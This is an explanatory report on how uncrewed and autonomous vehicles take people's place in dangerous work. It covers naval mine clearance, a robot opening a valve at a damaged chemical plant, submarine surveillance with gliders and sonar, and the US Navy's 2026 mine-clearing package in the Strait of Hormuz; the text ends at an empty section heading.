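# Autonomous systems in place of people in dangerous environments: underwater surveillance and search and rescue

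## What does it mean to replace a person with a machine?

An uncrewed vehicle is a machine that travels with no one aboard. Navies, armies and rescue services use such vehicles for dangerous work such as finding sea mines, carrying wounded soldiers away from a front, and entering buildings after a fire or a collapse. A person steers some of them from a distance, through a cable or a radio link, while others steer themselves for at least part of the way. The machine takes a person's place in danger, but what this replacement involves varies a good deal from job to job.

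To dispose of a sea mine, a clearance diver, a naval diver trained in explosives, swims up to it, identifies it and attaches a charge. Some mines explode on contact. Influence mines react to a ship's magnetic, acoustic or pressure signature, according to the British website Vernon Link, and a diver has a signature too. Divers are generally safer in pairs, but according to an edition of the U.S. Navy's diving manual, a second diver near an influence mine doubles the time that people spend on the bottom and adds another signature that might set the mine off. The officer in charge may therefore send one diver, wearing a full face mask, if the mine seems a bigger hazard than diving alone. The aim is in effect to limit exposure, which is the number of people in danger multiplied by the time they spend there.

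The Royal Navy (2026) has trained its divers to send a machine on that swim. The Defender is a small submersible that an operator controls from a laptop, either in a boat or in a shipping container on a larger ship. It can travel to preset coordinates by itself or be steered manually, and it sends back video and sonar images as it moves. The operator positions it against the mine, and a device called Viper nails a demolition charge to the casing. The Defender then backs away, unreeling a firing cable, and the operator detonates the charge from a safe distance.

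Nobody has swum to the mine, but many people are still involved. A team of about a dozen was to join the support ship carrying two of these systems, and a separate group of specialists would first locate the suspected mine with sonar. The divers also kept their old skills in case the system failed. This was a realistic precaution. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that in the strait in 2026, American divers could still approach mines and attach charges after drones had found them.

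"Replacing personnel" can mean moving a person out of danger, reducing the number of people a job needs, or handing a decision to a machine. The Defender moves the diver away from the explosive. It is unclear whether it reduces the number of people needed, because the Royal Navy gives no figure for the dive team it would replace. The operator still decides whether to fire.

The difference between these meanings is clearer in a case from a German chemical plant. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to a fire there in November 2024, after which the damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. A valve had to be opened to let in an inert gas, but turning it might cause the explosion. Operators more than 200 metres away drove a tracked robot to the valve and opened it with an improvised extension to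 the robot's arm. The robot ran no assistance software. A university team steered it, a robotics centre helped with planning, the regional emergency services led the task force, and two fire brigades handled logistics and safety. A member of the plant's crisis team identified the correct reactor and valve for the operators from the camera images.

The robot was exposed to the danger while people made every decision, and turning one valve required several organisations. It was already too dangerous to send a plant worker, so the robot did not replace one. Without the robot, the valve would have stayed shut until somebody found another way. This comparison with what would have happened otherwise, the counterfactual, matters for any claim about lives saved, because a machine can do valuable work without sparing an identifiable person from injury.

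A force still needs people to run its remotely operated machines. Moutso acknowledges this in a footnote to *Disruptive Underwater Unmanned Vehicle (UUV) Technologies in the Future Fleet*, an otherwise enthusiastic essay. Taking people off a vessel reduces the risk to them, but until the vessel can function autonomously it "does little to reduce the demand on personnel". RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) makes the same point about ground robots. Most still need an operator, so they do not drastically cut the number of people required, but the operator survives when a shell destroys the robot.

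Neither piece counts staff, but some underwater teams are small. *Underwater drones to seek and destroy mines* (Mallett, 2023) describes a Canadian system with a portable vehicle that as few as two operators can deploy. To know whether this reduces staffing much, a navy would have to add the maintainers, the analysts who read the sonar images and the crew of the launching ship, then compare the total with the dive team that previously covered the same area.

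### Who acts when the link is lost

Manufacturers and navies use the word "autonomous" loosely. When the Royal Navy (2025) received a new minesweeping system, which sets off mines harmlessly by imitating a ship's signature, the programme director called it both "fully autonomous" and "operated remotely from land or sea". Both descriptions may be true of different parts of a mission. A more useful test of autonomy is who, or what, acts next if the communication link fails.

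Under remote operation, a person steers the machine throughout, so nobody is steering when the link fails. This is a common danger in war. RAND notes that jamming, bad weather or terrain can interrupt a radio link, and that a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, can still break under shrapnel or snag on rough ground. Software can help the operator drive. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, describes "safeguarded" systems, which refuse commands likely to cause a collision or a rollover, and "shared control", in which the person gives a direction and the robot works out the detailed movements. In both cases the operator still decides what the robot should do, and a robot that can only refuse bad commands has nothing to act on once commands stop arriving.

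Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out the task while a person watches and can intervene. *Hector UI* (2025) describes rescue robots supervised in this way. The operator sees the planned route and a list of tasks, can pause or stop the mission at any time, and may get a request to confirm that the robot has found a victim. If the link fails, the robot may be able to continue, but the operator can no longer stop it or answer its request. Whether it then carries on, waits or turns back depends on instructions people gave it beforehand.

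A fully autonomous machine would complete the whole mission and handle unexpected events without needing a communications link. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, Furgolle (2026) requires full autonomy to match a human crew on complex missions and considers this a distant prospect under water. Today's underwater vehicles can avoid obstacles and adjust their routes, but largely within parameters that people have programmed.

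These categories overlap, sometimes during a single trip. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which a commander orders a ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery and to report back with a recommendation if any deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. Approval arrives when it is already partway along the detour.

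Hepworth and colleagues see this as disciplined initiative, the behaviour a commander would want from a good subordinate. One could equally say that the vehicle broke the commander's limit and that the approval came too late to control anything. We can't tell from the story which reading is better, because its inventors also decided that the detour would go well. The story does show that the decision about long detours passed from the commander to the machine when the link failed, even though the vehicle, software and orders stayed the same.

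The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has its own scale for merchant ships, with four degrees of autonomy. gCaptain lists them as automated support for a crew on board, remote control with seafarers still aboard, remote control of an empty ship, and full autonomy. The second and third degrees change where the people are, and only full autonomy changes who makes the decisions. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, aboard or not, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

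### The vehicles, and how to judge them

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater vehicle with no one aboard, whether a person or its own software steers it. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is a UUV that a person steers, usually through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a UUV that carries out at least part of its mission without a person steering. Some writers reserve "AUV" for fully autonomous craft, but Furgolle admits that this would exclude many vehicles sold as AUVs.

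Navies often use the types together in mine countermeasures, the work of finding, identifying and destroying or avoiding sea mines. The Royal Navy (2024) sent a team of five to a NATO exercise in the Baltic with an AUV that scanned the seabed on its own and a Defender that streamed live pictures to its operator. (Since the Defender can also make its own way to preset coordinates, it is arguably an AUV for that part of the trip.)

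The equivalent on land is the uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), a wheeled or tracked robot with no driver aboard. Ukraine uses UGVs to carry supplies and for casualty evacuation, which means moving a wounded person towards medical care in a vehicle that does not need to have medical staff or equipment.

Three measures help in judging whether a machine can replace a person. Reliability is the chance that the machine will complete a mission, or run for a stated time, without failing. Operational availability is the share of time it is fit to start its mission. The loss rate is the share of vehicles destroyed, disabled or not recovered per mission or engagement.

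A high loss rate can result from successful missions. The SeaFox, the mine-disposal vehicle in the Canadian system that Mallett describes, carries a built-in charge, so each successful attack destroys the vehicle. Poor reliability is a more serious problem, because if the machine fails at the mine and the job is urgent, a diver may have to do it instead.

### The dangers

Divers who work on mines are at risk from the water as well as the explosives. The U.S. Naval Academy's *EOD MQS Information Sheet* describes a breathing apparatus with low magnetic properties that lets American ordnance-disposal divers work as deep as 300 feet (about 90 metres). The trade publication Ocean Science & Technology explains that diving at depth can cause decompression sickness, in which dissolved gas forms bubbles in the body as the pressure drops, as well as pressure injuries and nitrogen narcosis, which clouds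 judgement. Visibility can also fall to almost nothing.

Furgolle writes that divers who work below roughly 180 metres need from a few days to a month to decompress. Replacing a diver with a machine at that depth therefore saves the decompression time as well as the hours of work on the seabed. Even in shallower water, clearance diving is effective but slow, very risky and "extremely limited in coverage", according to a Canadian naval officer whom Mallett quotes.

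Cold water makes small equipment faults more dangerous for divers. The Primer (2024), a U.S. Navy magazine on ordnance disposal, quotes a diver on polar work in water at 29 °F (just under −1.5 °C), where a torn suit or frozen equipment adds risk to an otherwise routine dive. Ice overhead also blocks the direct route to the surface.

On land, several hazards often occur together. In the German plant, Lichtenfeld and colleagues faced explosive gas, hydrochloric acid and a floor that might give way, and the corrosive surroundings damaged the robot's seals and tracks. A couple of hundred metres and some solid walls were enough to protect its operators. Operators on a modern front line need far more distance. RAND reports that in Ukraine the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line. Operators who stay close enough for a dependable radio signal, or who control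 the robot by cable, may avoid the most dangerous ground but still be within the enemy's range.

### Early history

The first underwater drones were built for science with military money. In the 1950s the US Office of Naval Research paid for work on a vehicle to explore the Arctic, and the University of Washington produced the Special Purpose Underwater Research Vehicle, or SPURV. Operators controlled it with sound waves. It could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours, measuring temperature and conductivity, and the university used it until 1979. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963, the US Navy wanted a better way than the diving bell to rescue people from the deep sea, and a way to retrieve lost torpedoes and bombs from the seabed. As Furgolle recounts, it chose a crewed vehicle for the rescue work. The technology still contributed to uncrewed craft, and in the 1970s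 and 1980s the oil industry developed remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) for offshore fields too deep for divers.

Western navies later adopted ROVs for mine warfare, mainly to reduce the risk to clearance divers. On land, one of the first widely recognised uses of robots at a disaster site was at the collapsed World Trade Center in 2001, according to Lichtenfeld and colleagues. A decade later, robots helped with inspection and removal work at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2012 the US Navy sent specialised SeaFox vehicles to the Persian Gulf to clear mines, according to the trade site Naval Technology. The SeaFox could use its own sonar to return to a suspected mine, while a fibre-optic line connected it to people at a safe distance.

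## How does an uncrewed vehicle keep watch underwater?

A fibre-optic line like the SeaFox's can reach from a ship to a suspected mine, but it is impractical for a vehicle that listens for submarines across hundreds of kilometres of ocean. For most of such a patrol, nobody can see where the vehicle is or tell it what to do, so people do most of their work before it enters the water and after it sends back a report.

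The gap between Greenland, Iceland and the UK is a corridor from the Arctic to the Atlantic that matters for tracking the submarines of Russia's Northern Fleet. Britain is buying a surveillance service for the area, Atlantic Net, which will combine uncrewed vessels, underwater sensors and AI analysis (Chapman, 2026, *UK to deter Russian undersea threats in Atlantic Net initiative*).

### Planning and launch

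Planners first study the water conditions. Furgolle expects an autonomous vehicle to need charts of depth and currents, and profiles of how temperature changes with depth. Sound bends as temperature, pressure and salinity change, so a submarine that is easy to hear at one depth may be inaudible at another. Planners use this information to choose the route and the listening depth. They also write rules for what the vehicle should do if it detects something, loses track of its position or runs low on power.

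Survey ships gather this information slowly, and states do not necessarily share it. Other uncrewed vehicles now gather some of it. According to the Royal Navy's *Boost to ocean data collection thanks to new contract* (2026), the service is buying gliders and drifting floats for its oceanographers, partly to support its North Atlantic plans. A photograph in Strachan's *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (2026) shows American personnel preparing to launch ten gliders from one survey ship, as part of an effort to deploy more than 50 worldwide. With gliders, the ship does not have to take every measurement itself, but a crew still has to sail it to the launch point.

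Size largely determines how a vehicle gets into the water. The cranes and davits on ordinary ships can lift no more than one or two tonnes, according to Furgolle, so the largest vehicles need a pier or a specialised ship. Most underwater vehicles cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save energy. At 5 knots, a vehicle that leaves from shore needs more than two days to cover 500 km, and it uses part of its battery charge before the patrol begins. A ship can carry it there instead, but that puts a crew at sea.

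### Why water forces autonomy

An uncrewed vehicle underwater relies on sound, which travels well through water, though much more slowly than radio waves travel. Light fades quickly in seawater, which also absorbs radio waves, including the signals from navigation satellites. Very low radio frequencies can penetrate a few tens of metres, but they require antennas several kilometres long, which no small vehicle can carry.

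An acoustic signal travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so it takes 20 seconds to cover 30 km, and the reply takes another 20. A vehicle moving at 5 knots would travel about 100 metres between sending a message and receiving the answer, so nobody could steer it round an obstacle from that distance.

An acoustic link also carries very little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image would take more than two hours to send, while a 100-byte message with a time, a position and a probable identification would take less than a second. Actual rates depend on distance, noise and equipment. Designers put so much computing power on the vehicle because, when it can't send its recordings to an analyst, its own software has to select the important ones.

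### Finding its way

A submerged vehicle estimates its position from its own movements. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then the speeds to get distance. Any sensor error carries through both steps. If an accelerometer reads too high by one hundred-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the calculated position will be off by about 18 metres after ten minutes, and this error at first grows with the square of the time.

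Engineers limit this error by measuring speed directly. A Doppler velocity log sends pulses of sound towards the seabed at an angle and measures how the vehicle's movement changes the pitch of the echo:

frequency shift = 2 × transmitted frequency × speed × cos(angle) ÷ speed of sound

Here the angle is between the beam and the direction of travel. For a 300-kilohertz beam that points 60 degrees below the horizontal, on a vehicle moving at 2.5 metres per second, the shift is 500 hertz. Combining several beams gives the vehicle's speed and direction over the seabed. The computer then needs only one summation to find the position, and the position error grows roughly in proportion to the distance travelled.

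If the error is 0.1% of the distance travelled, a vehicle's estimate of its position will be off by 500 metres after 500 km. That is accurate enough for a warning that a submarine has entered the gap, but if the vehicle has photographed a suspicious object beside a cable, whoever goes to look may have to search nearly 0.8 square kilometres of seabed. The method also depends on an echo from the bottom. In very deep water the log may only measure speed relative to the surrounding water, so a current can carry the vehicle off course without changing the reading.

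The vehicle can correct its position by surfacing for a satellite fix, but this risks discovery. It can also measure its distance from acoustic beacons at known locations, or match the shape of the seabed to a chart. Each method needs something that may be missing in a distant or hostile area. Furgolle thinks navigation is still a crucial problem for vehicles that must do more than follow a programmed or regular route.

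### Listening and making images

Passive sonar only listens, so it uses little power and doesn't reveal the vehicle. This suits a long patrol, but telling which direction a sound comes from requires a long row of underwater microphones. The row should stretch over several wavelengths, and passive detection works mainly at low frequencies, where wavelengths are long. At 100 hertz, a sound wave is 15 metres long, while a typical glider is about two metres long. Larger vehicles can tow the microphones behind them on a cable. Strachan describes one such array, from the British company SEA, that is only 20 millimetres thick.

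Active sonar measures range immediately by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. If the echo returns after four seconds, the object is 3 km away. However, the pulses drain the battery and can alert a submarine. A network can divide the work between sensors. At Exercise Lanternfish in July 2026, according to Strachan, passive sonar on seabed sensor nodes detected underwater vehicles, and an active sonobuoy (a floating sonar of the kind aircraft drop) located them.

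Vehicles that inspect cables or the seabed use much higher frequencies to make pictures. At 100 kilohertz the wavelength is 15 millimetres, and a sonar half a metre long produces a beam about 0.03 radians wide. At a range of 200 metres the beam is 6 metres across, which would blur a small object into its surroundings. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining the echoes from many pulses as the vehicle moves, as though one very long sonar had received them all. In theory it can separate objects about half the real sonar's length apart, or 25 centimetres here, at any range. But the computer has to work out how the sonar moved between pulses to within a fraction of a wavelength, so a vehicle that can't hold a steady course produces poor images.

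### Deciding what made the sound

Sonar operators learn to tell a submarine from a fishing boat, a whale or the noise of the sea. On an uncrewed vehicle, software trained on past recordings does the first sorting. It gives each sound a score and reports those that score above a threshold people have set. A lower threshold misses fewer submarines but produces more false alarms.

Submarines are rare, which makes it harder to choose how readily the software should report one. Imagine that a network picks up 10,000 sounds in a month and that ten of them come from submarines. Software that recognises 90% of submarine sounds and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct reports and about 100 false alarms, so only about one report in twelve would be right. With a stricter threshold, it might recognise 70% of submarine sounds and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. It would then produce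 seven correct reports and about ten false alarms, but miss three submarine sounds.

The better result depends on how the navy responds. If it sends a patrol aircraft after every report, 100 false alarms a month could take up more crew time than the sensors save. If the sensors only help analysts decide where to listen next, false alarms waste much less time.

The German company Helsing has trained its Lura software on decades of naval sonar recordings. According to Army Recognition's *UK reveals SG-1 Fathom drone as an undersea shield against Russian submarine*, Lura can classify sounds ten times quieter than earlier AI systems could, and do it dozens of times faster than a human team. To judge how many aircraft and analysts it needs, a navy would also have to know how often Lura misses a target or raises a false alarm.

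People also have to keep the software up to date. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes a trial near Hawaii in July in which helicopters dropped sonobuoys and Lockheed Martin's software helped the crews identify the sounds. The company says operators on the ground retrained the software on new sounds in minutes and sent the results to the helicopter over a data link. A helicopter has a radio link throughout its flight, but a submerged glider would have to surface or use an acoustic link, which might take hours to transfer even a small update.

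### Reporting and recovery

Once the software has flagged a sound, the vehicle can send a short acoustic message to a relay, release a buoy, raise a mast, or surface and use radio. The acoustic message needs a relay within range, and the other methods may give away the vehicle's position. The Ghost Shark, a large Australian vehicle, has two masts that it can raise, as Newdick and Rogoway (2026) show in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*. Strachan imagines a large vehicle that stays deep and releases a small one to carry its report to the surface. Cellula Robotics and ecoSUB demonstrated a version of this in 2022.

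The US Navy's Lanternfish exercise tested a full chain from sensor to operator. According to an Anduril press release, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, 2026), a sonar on the company's seabed node detected an intruding underwater vehicle moving through a channel. Software automatically passed the track into the Navy's command system, and within seconds an operator saw it on a screen and could act. The company says the sonar consistently detects medium and large vehicles, but it publishes no error rates. Reporting from a channel is also much easier than reporting from the middle of the Atlantic.

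Sharing reports between countries is also a problem, because vehicles from different makers may use incompatible software. NATO wants a common underwater network, and a consortium led by the Swedish company Saab finished the project's first phase in November 2026, according to Singsit's *Saab-led consortium completes first phase of Nato underwater network* (2026).

At the end of the patrol, a crew usually lifts the vehicle out of the water, unless it can return to a pier. Technicians recharge it and check it for corrosion and damage. Analysts can listen to the full recordings and look for anything the software missed. If the vehicle never comes back, analysts have only the short messages it sent, and an adversary may have taken the vehicle.

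One person can direct several gliders, according to Navy Leaders' *Helsing Pushing Hard To Extend Scope Of Acoustic Surveillance System*. That takes fewer people than giving each vehicle a crew, but the operator still depends on maintainers and analysts, and Furgolle adds mission planners and logistics workers to that list. Furgolle also warns that navies may struggle to recruit and keep people with these skills.

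### Energy and the choice of vehicle

The battery limits nearly everything a vehicle does on patrol. The power needed for propulsion rises with roughly the cube of speed, so going twice as fast takes about eight times the power. The trip takes half as long, so propulsion uses about four times as much energy per kilometre. Going too slowly also reduces range, because the sonar and computers draw power throughout the trip. In this simple model, a vehicle travels farthest when propulsion takes half as much power as everything else on board.

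Cellula's Guardian, which runs on a fuel cell, has a stated range of 5,000 km and can stay submerged for 45 days. If it covered its full range in that time, it would average about 2.5 knots, which is fast enough to patrol a fixed area but far too slow to follow a submarine that is evading it.

Gliders save energy by using no propeller for most or all of the trip. A pump makes the glider slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward movement. Helsing says its Fathom glider can operate for up to three months. It is about two metres long and weighs 60 kg, and it can cruise or sit on the seabed and listen. It has little power to spare for active sonar.

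Medium AUVs carry better instruments but have less endurance. The REMUS 600, an American model, weighs about 240 kg and is more than four metres long. The Royal Navy has ordered the related REMUS 620 for minehunting under a £142 million contract, according to Chapman's *Royal Navy to receive HII's REMUS 620 UUVs in new £142m deal* (2026). Extra-large vehicles have room for more batteries and for cargo. Anduril's Dive-XL can carry three payload modules, including smaller underwater vehicles, and has a stated range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km), as Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*.

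Fixed sensors use no energy for propulsion, and those with a cable to shore can also avoid the limits of batteries and acoustic links. But they can't follow a target, and covering a large area takes many of them. Furgolle cites a range of about 20 nautical miles for an American seabed sensor called TRAPS against a submarine moving at 15 knots, and estimates that about 25 would cover a square 200 nautical miles on each side. However, 25 sensors set out in a grid would leave gaps between their circles of coverage, missing about a fifth of the square. Full coverage would take about 40 or more. A quieter submarine would require more still, since halving the detection range quadruples the number of sensors needed.

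| Type | Endurance | Payload | Effect on crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | Up to three months for Fathom | One or a few low-power sensors | Saves some ship time, and one operator can direct several |
| Medium AUV | Usually hours to a few days | Imaging sonar and cameras | Keeps people away from the hazard, but still needs a launch team and analysts |
| Extra-large AUV | Weeks, with 45 days stated for Guardian | Towed sonar, smaller vehicles, weapons | Could take over some patrols by ships or submarines |
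| Fixed sensors | Months to years, depending on the power supply | Underwater microphones and processors | No crew on station, but ships have to lay and repair them |

### Where the programmes stand

Helsing and its partners ran trials of several Fathom gliders together off the west coast of Scotland in July 2025, after three months of preparation. Naval News' *Helsing completes at-sea trials of integrated Fathom / Lura UUV capability* (2025) reports that the teams deliberately tested the design to its limits. The trial gliders had 3D-printed wings, and Helsing concluded that production gliders would need stronger wings made by a different method. It aimed to have gliders ready for deployment in 2026. UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy will trial SG-1 drone subs under Atlantic Bastion* reports that the Ministry of Defence confirmed a Royal Navy trial but disclosed no order quantities.

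Atlantic Net is behind schedule. The Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *ATLANTIC NET* (2025), gave 17 December 2025 as the estimated date for choosing a contractor. Scott reported in *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner* (2026) that the ministry was still weeks from a decision in April 2026 and wanted the service running by the end of that year. Five groups were still competing, one led by Helsing and another by Anduril. On 10 November the ministry announced a £90 million agreement with another company, Ocean Infinity Solutions, and the service is now due to start in 2027. Ocean Infinity was one of Helsing's partners on the Fathom project, so the gliders could still be used in the network.

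The company will own and run the equipment while the Royal Navy oversees it. Information will go to a naval commander ashore. In a second phase, Atlantic Bastion, the navy intends to connect the uncrewed network to its ships and other crewed forces, according to Naval News' *UK Takes First Acquisition Steps for Atlantic Net ASW ISR Capability* (2025). For this phase, the Norwegian firm Kongsberg Maritime has proposed an uncrewed surface ship to hunt submarines, but the navy has not set a requirement or a timetable for one, according to Shephard's *Kongsberg Maritime and Thales UK team on Arctic Hunter Type 92 proposal*.

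Australia has got further with large vehicles. In an October 2026 statement, reproduced in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), its defence industry minister said that Ghost Sharks were leaving the factory "at an increasing rate". The government is spending A$1.7 billion on the fleet. The statement also introduced new payloads, including sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones, which give the vehicle uses well beyond surveillance. Britain is also looking beyond surveillance, and its experimental Excalibur has fired a heavyweight torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

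In the United States, Boeing's extra-large Orca vehicle is about five years late. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) attributes this estimate to a July report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. In March 2026, the US Navy and the Pentagon's innovation unit chose Anduril's Dive-XL for a newer project, after what the company called the longest demonstration by any vehicle of its class. Anduril was to run another extended demonstration within four months of the contract. In November, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that the United States still had no major operational programme for large underwater vehicles.

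### Is military autonomy still "embryonic"?

In January 2026, Furgolle argued that the technologies for fully autonomous military underwater vehicles had advanced unevenly, with communications and endurance behind the rest. Many of the extra-large vehicles were demonstrators that had not yet been proven in operations. Navies also lacked the maintenance bases and trained staff to use them in large numbers.

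The programmes have advanced since then. Australia is producing vehicles in a factory, Anduril reports longer voyages, and Lanternfish showed software passing a warning to a navy without a person relaying it. Makers can also point out that a patrol vehicle doesn't need a submarine captain's judgement, only the ability to stay out for weeks, recognise a likely submarine and send a short message.

This is a good argument that surveillance vehicles are useful, but it doesn't refute Furgolle. He distinguishes endurance from mission autonomy, the ability to carry out a mission and adapt to surroundings without outside help. A vehicle that travels 2,000 nautical miles along a planned route hasn't necessarily shown that it could respond sensibly to a submarine, a fishing net or a failed sensor. In the Lanternfish chain, the software gave the warning and an operator decided how to respond. Better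 AI could improve both recognition and planning, and Furgolle expects progress to depend on it, but it won't make the acoustic link much faster or put more energy in the battery.

A vehicle that would replace a submarine crew on a complex mission is therefore still "embryonic", but a sensor that listens in one area and signals for help is more developed than that.

### Replacing crews, or watching new places

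The makers' main argument for uncrewed vehicles is coverage. James Dickie of the French company Thales says in Willett's *Thales details evolving uncrewed ASW technologies* (2026) that the fundamental difficulty in hunting submarines is being present and staying there. The passage between northern Norway and Svalbard is 950 km wide, and it is only one of those NATO wants to watch. NATO's navies have too few submarines, frigates and patrol aircraft to cover such distances continuously, and buying enough would cost too much.

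If that is right, many of the new vehicles will monitor water that no crew was patrolling. They may give a navy much better warning without removing anyone from danger, and may even create work for crews, since somebody has to investigate what the sensors detect. Helsing plans for gliders to find possible targets so that crewed ships and aircraft can concentrate on locating them precisely. Anduril's maritime chief, Shane Arnott, similarly describes robots that "supplement the crewed systems".

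Captain Chris Hill, the Royal Navy officer in charge of the British project, told a conference in April that Atlantic Net was there "to augment, not replace, crewed platforms and fixed systems", and that it would reduce the risk during a period of transition for some British forces. Furgolle writes more bluntly that the Royal Navy lacks conventional ships and submarines while the Russian threat is growing. If so, the network would partly fill in for crews Britain needs but lacks. Germany similarly wants six large reconnaissance drones alongside six to nine submarines by 2035, so that it can do more without finding many more sailors.

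The case for replacing people is stronger close to the seabed, where the alternative may be a diver. Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) describes two vehicles used to inspect undersea infrastructure during Lanternfish, a six-week exercise in American and Australian waters. Royal Navy divers operated the Defender, a small remotely operated vehicle they also use against mines, and survey specialists ran an AUV called the Gavia. The divers were still part of the operation, but they could examine a suspicious object without swimming up to it.

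## Did underwater drones replace divers in the Strait of Hormuz?

While British divers were using robots to inspect the seabed at Lanternfish, American divers were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz during a war. The US Navy had spent years preparing to do this job without sending people into minefields. Machines seem to have done most of the searching, but divers still went into the water to deal with the mines.

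### From sonar contact to explosion

Mine hunting has four steps. Detection means finding an object on the seabed or in the water, and classification means judging whether it could be a mine. Identification confirms that it is one and establishes the type. Neutralisation destroys the mine or makes it harmless.

A machine can help with all of them. In the American system, an uncrewed boat tows a sonar along tracks that people have planned. One remote operator steers the boat round obstacles while another monitors the sonar, according to *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Analysts can search the recordings for possible mines once the boat is back.

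Someone then has to send a camera for a closer look. The Navy can destroy the mine with the Archerfish, a torpedo-shaped device about two metres long that carries an explosive charge and sends video to its operator through a cable. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and blows up with the mine, according to Reuters' *How the U.S. Could Clear Mines From the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

A diver is far too slow to search a shipping lane but can identify a mine by eye or touch and attach a charge to it. Navies also use divers to gather intelligence, which may be a reason to send one even when a robot could destroy the mine.

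Each handover between these steps takes time. Navies would like a group of uncrewed vehicles to find, identify and destroy mines in one operation, but "that doesn't exist today", Mark Bock of the French company Thales told Reuters in April 2026.

Minesweeping clears mines without searching for them first. An uncrewed boat tows a cable that produces a magnetic field and a device that imitates a ship's noise, and any mine that responds explodes. If nothing explodes, there may still be mines in the area, because some may not respond to the imitation and some are set to explode only after several ships have passed.

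### From wooden ships to robot boats

The US Navy's older mine ships, the Avenger class, sail into the minefield themselves. Their wooden hulls, encased in fibreglass, give them a low magnetic signature. Military Times credits the Navy's minesweepers with clearing more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War.

In 2025 the Navy retired the four Avengers based in Bahrain and replaced them with three Independence-class littoral combat ships. The new ships have aluminium hulls and must stay outside the minefield while their machines go in. Each ship carries a helicopter, which can use a laser to look for mines near the surface and can launch the Archerfish. It also carries two uncrewed boats that can tow the sonar or the sweep gear.

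The Secretary of the Navy certified the change in June 2025, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. The certification relied on both the new ships and the Navy's existing expeditionary mine forces, which are small teams that can work from shore or other vessels.

Captain David Chase, a retired officer helping to run the Navy's expeditionary warfare division, told a conference on 10 February 2026 that the Navy had reached the stage of "removing the man from the minefield". AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* reports that the Navy was buying 24 sets of the equipment. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran before the end of February.

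The old Bahrain ships were by then on their way to Philadelphia for disposal. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, admitted that the timing was ironic. He called the new equipment "a very, very good package" when fully working, but said that ships built for the job were the best solution (Navy Times, 2026).

Keeping people out of the minefield also depends on the radio link between the ship and its uncrewed boat. The link needs a line of sight, which limits how far away the ship can stay. According to a Navy briefing cited in *Demining Hormuz*, an investigation by Hunterbrook Media, the link's short range forced the ship to work near or even inside the minefield. If so, the plan could put a metal ship and its crew close to the mines that the boat was supposed to keep them away from.

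### What the Navy's tests had shown

In the best-known test result, the sweep system was fit to start a mission only 29% of the time when sailors used it from a littoral combat ship, according to DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*. This operational availability was well below the Navy's own minimum. If all six boats on the three ships did no better, fewer than two on average would be ready to sweep at any one time.

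That figure dates from 2022, and the equipment may have improved. But the Navy ran no operational tests of the mine package in the 2025 fiscal year, and in March 2026 DOT&E still rated the sweep system "not operationally suitable".

DOT&E could not judge the package as a whole. The Navy had put the helicopter's laser and mine-destroying system into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual initial operational testing, and had since supplied too little data to assess either one. It also told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry out the missing evaluation.

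A lack of data doesn't show failure, but the older evidence was discouraging. The mine-destroying system "cannot neutralize most of the mines" in the Navy's threat scenarios, according to a 2016 test report quoted by Military Times.

The briefing Hunterbrook obtained is more recent. On several missions the sonar recorded nothing, and the crew found out only when they analysed the data. The camera often couldn't confirm what lay on the bottom, even in the fairly clear water off southern California. Each mission needed more than four hours of maintenance and another hour and a half of calibration beforehand. Ethan Connell, a mine-warfare analyst, gave Military Times the same figures for preparation. Hunterbrook has an affiliated investment fund, which is a reason for some caution, though it says the fund had no positions related to the article.

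Captain Mike Sparks, a retired officer who commanded the Avenger-class *Dextrous* in the Persian Gulf, told Military Times, "I expect the technology they have out there is going to succeed." He had been critical of the new package at first but changed his mind as it developed. He said people had also doubted his ship in the early 2000s, and his crew proved them wrong. They even used its equipment in Iraqi rivers, although it was not designed for that.

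Sparks makes a good point that crews often get more out of equipment than a test suggests. But his own crew could adapt partly because they were there with the equipment. Connell says that sailors on the new ships probably couldn't repair some essential parts, such as the crane that lowers the boats, without the manufacturer's help. Sparks was also making a prediction, which the war could have tested.

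### The clearance, April to August 2026

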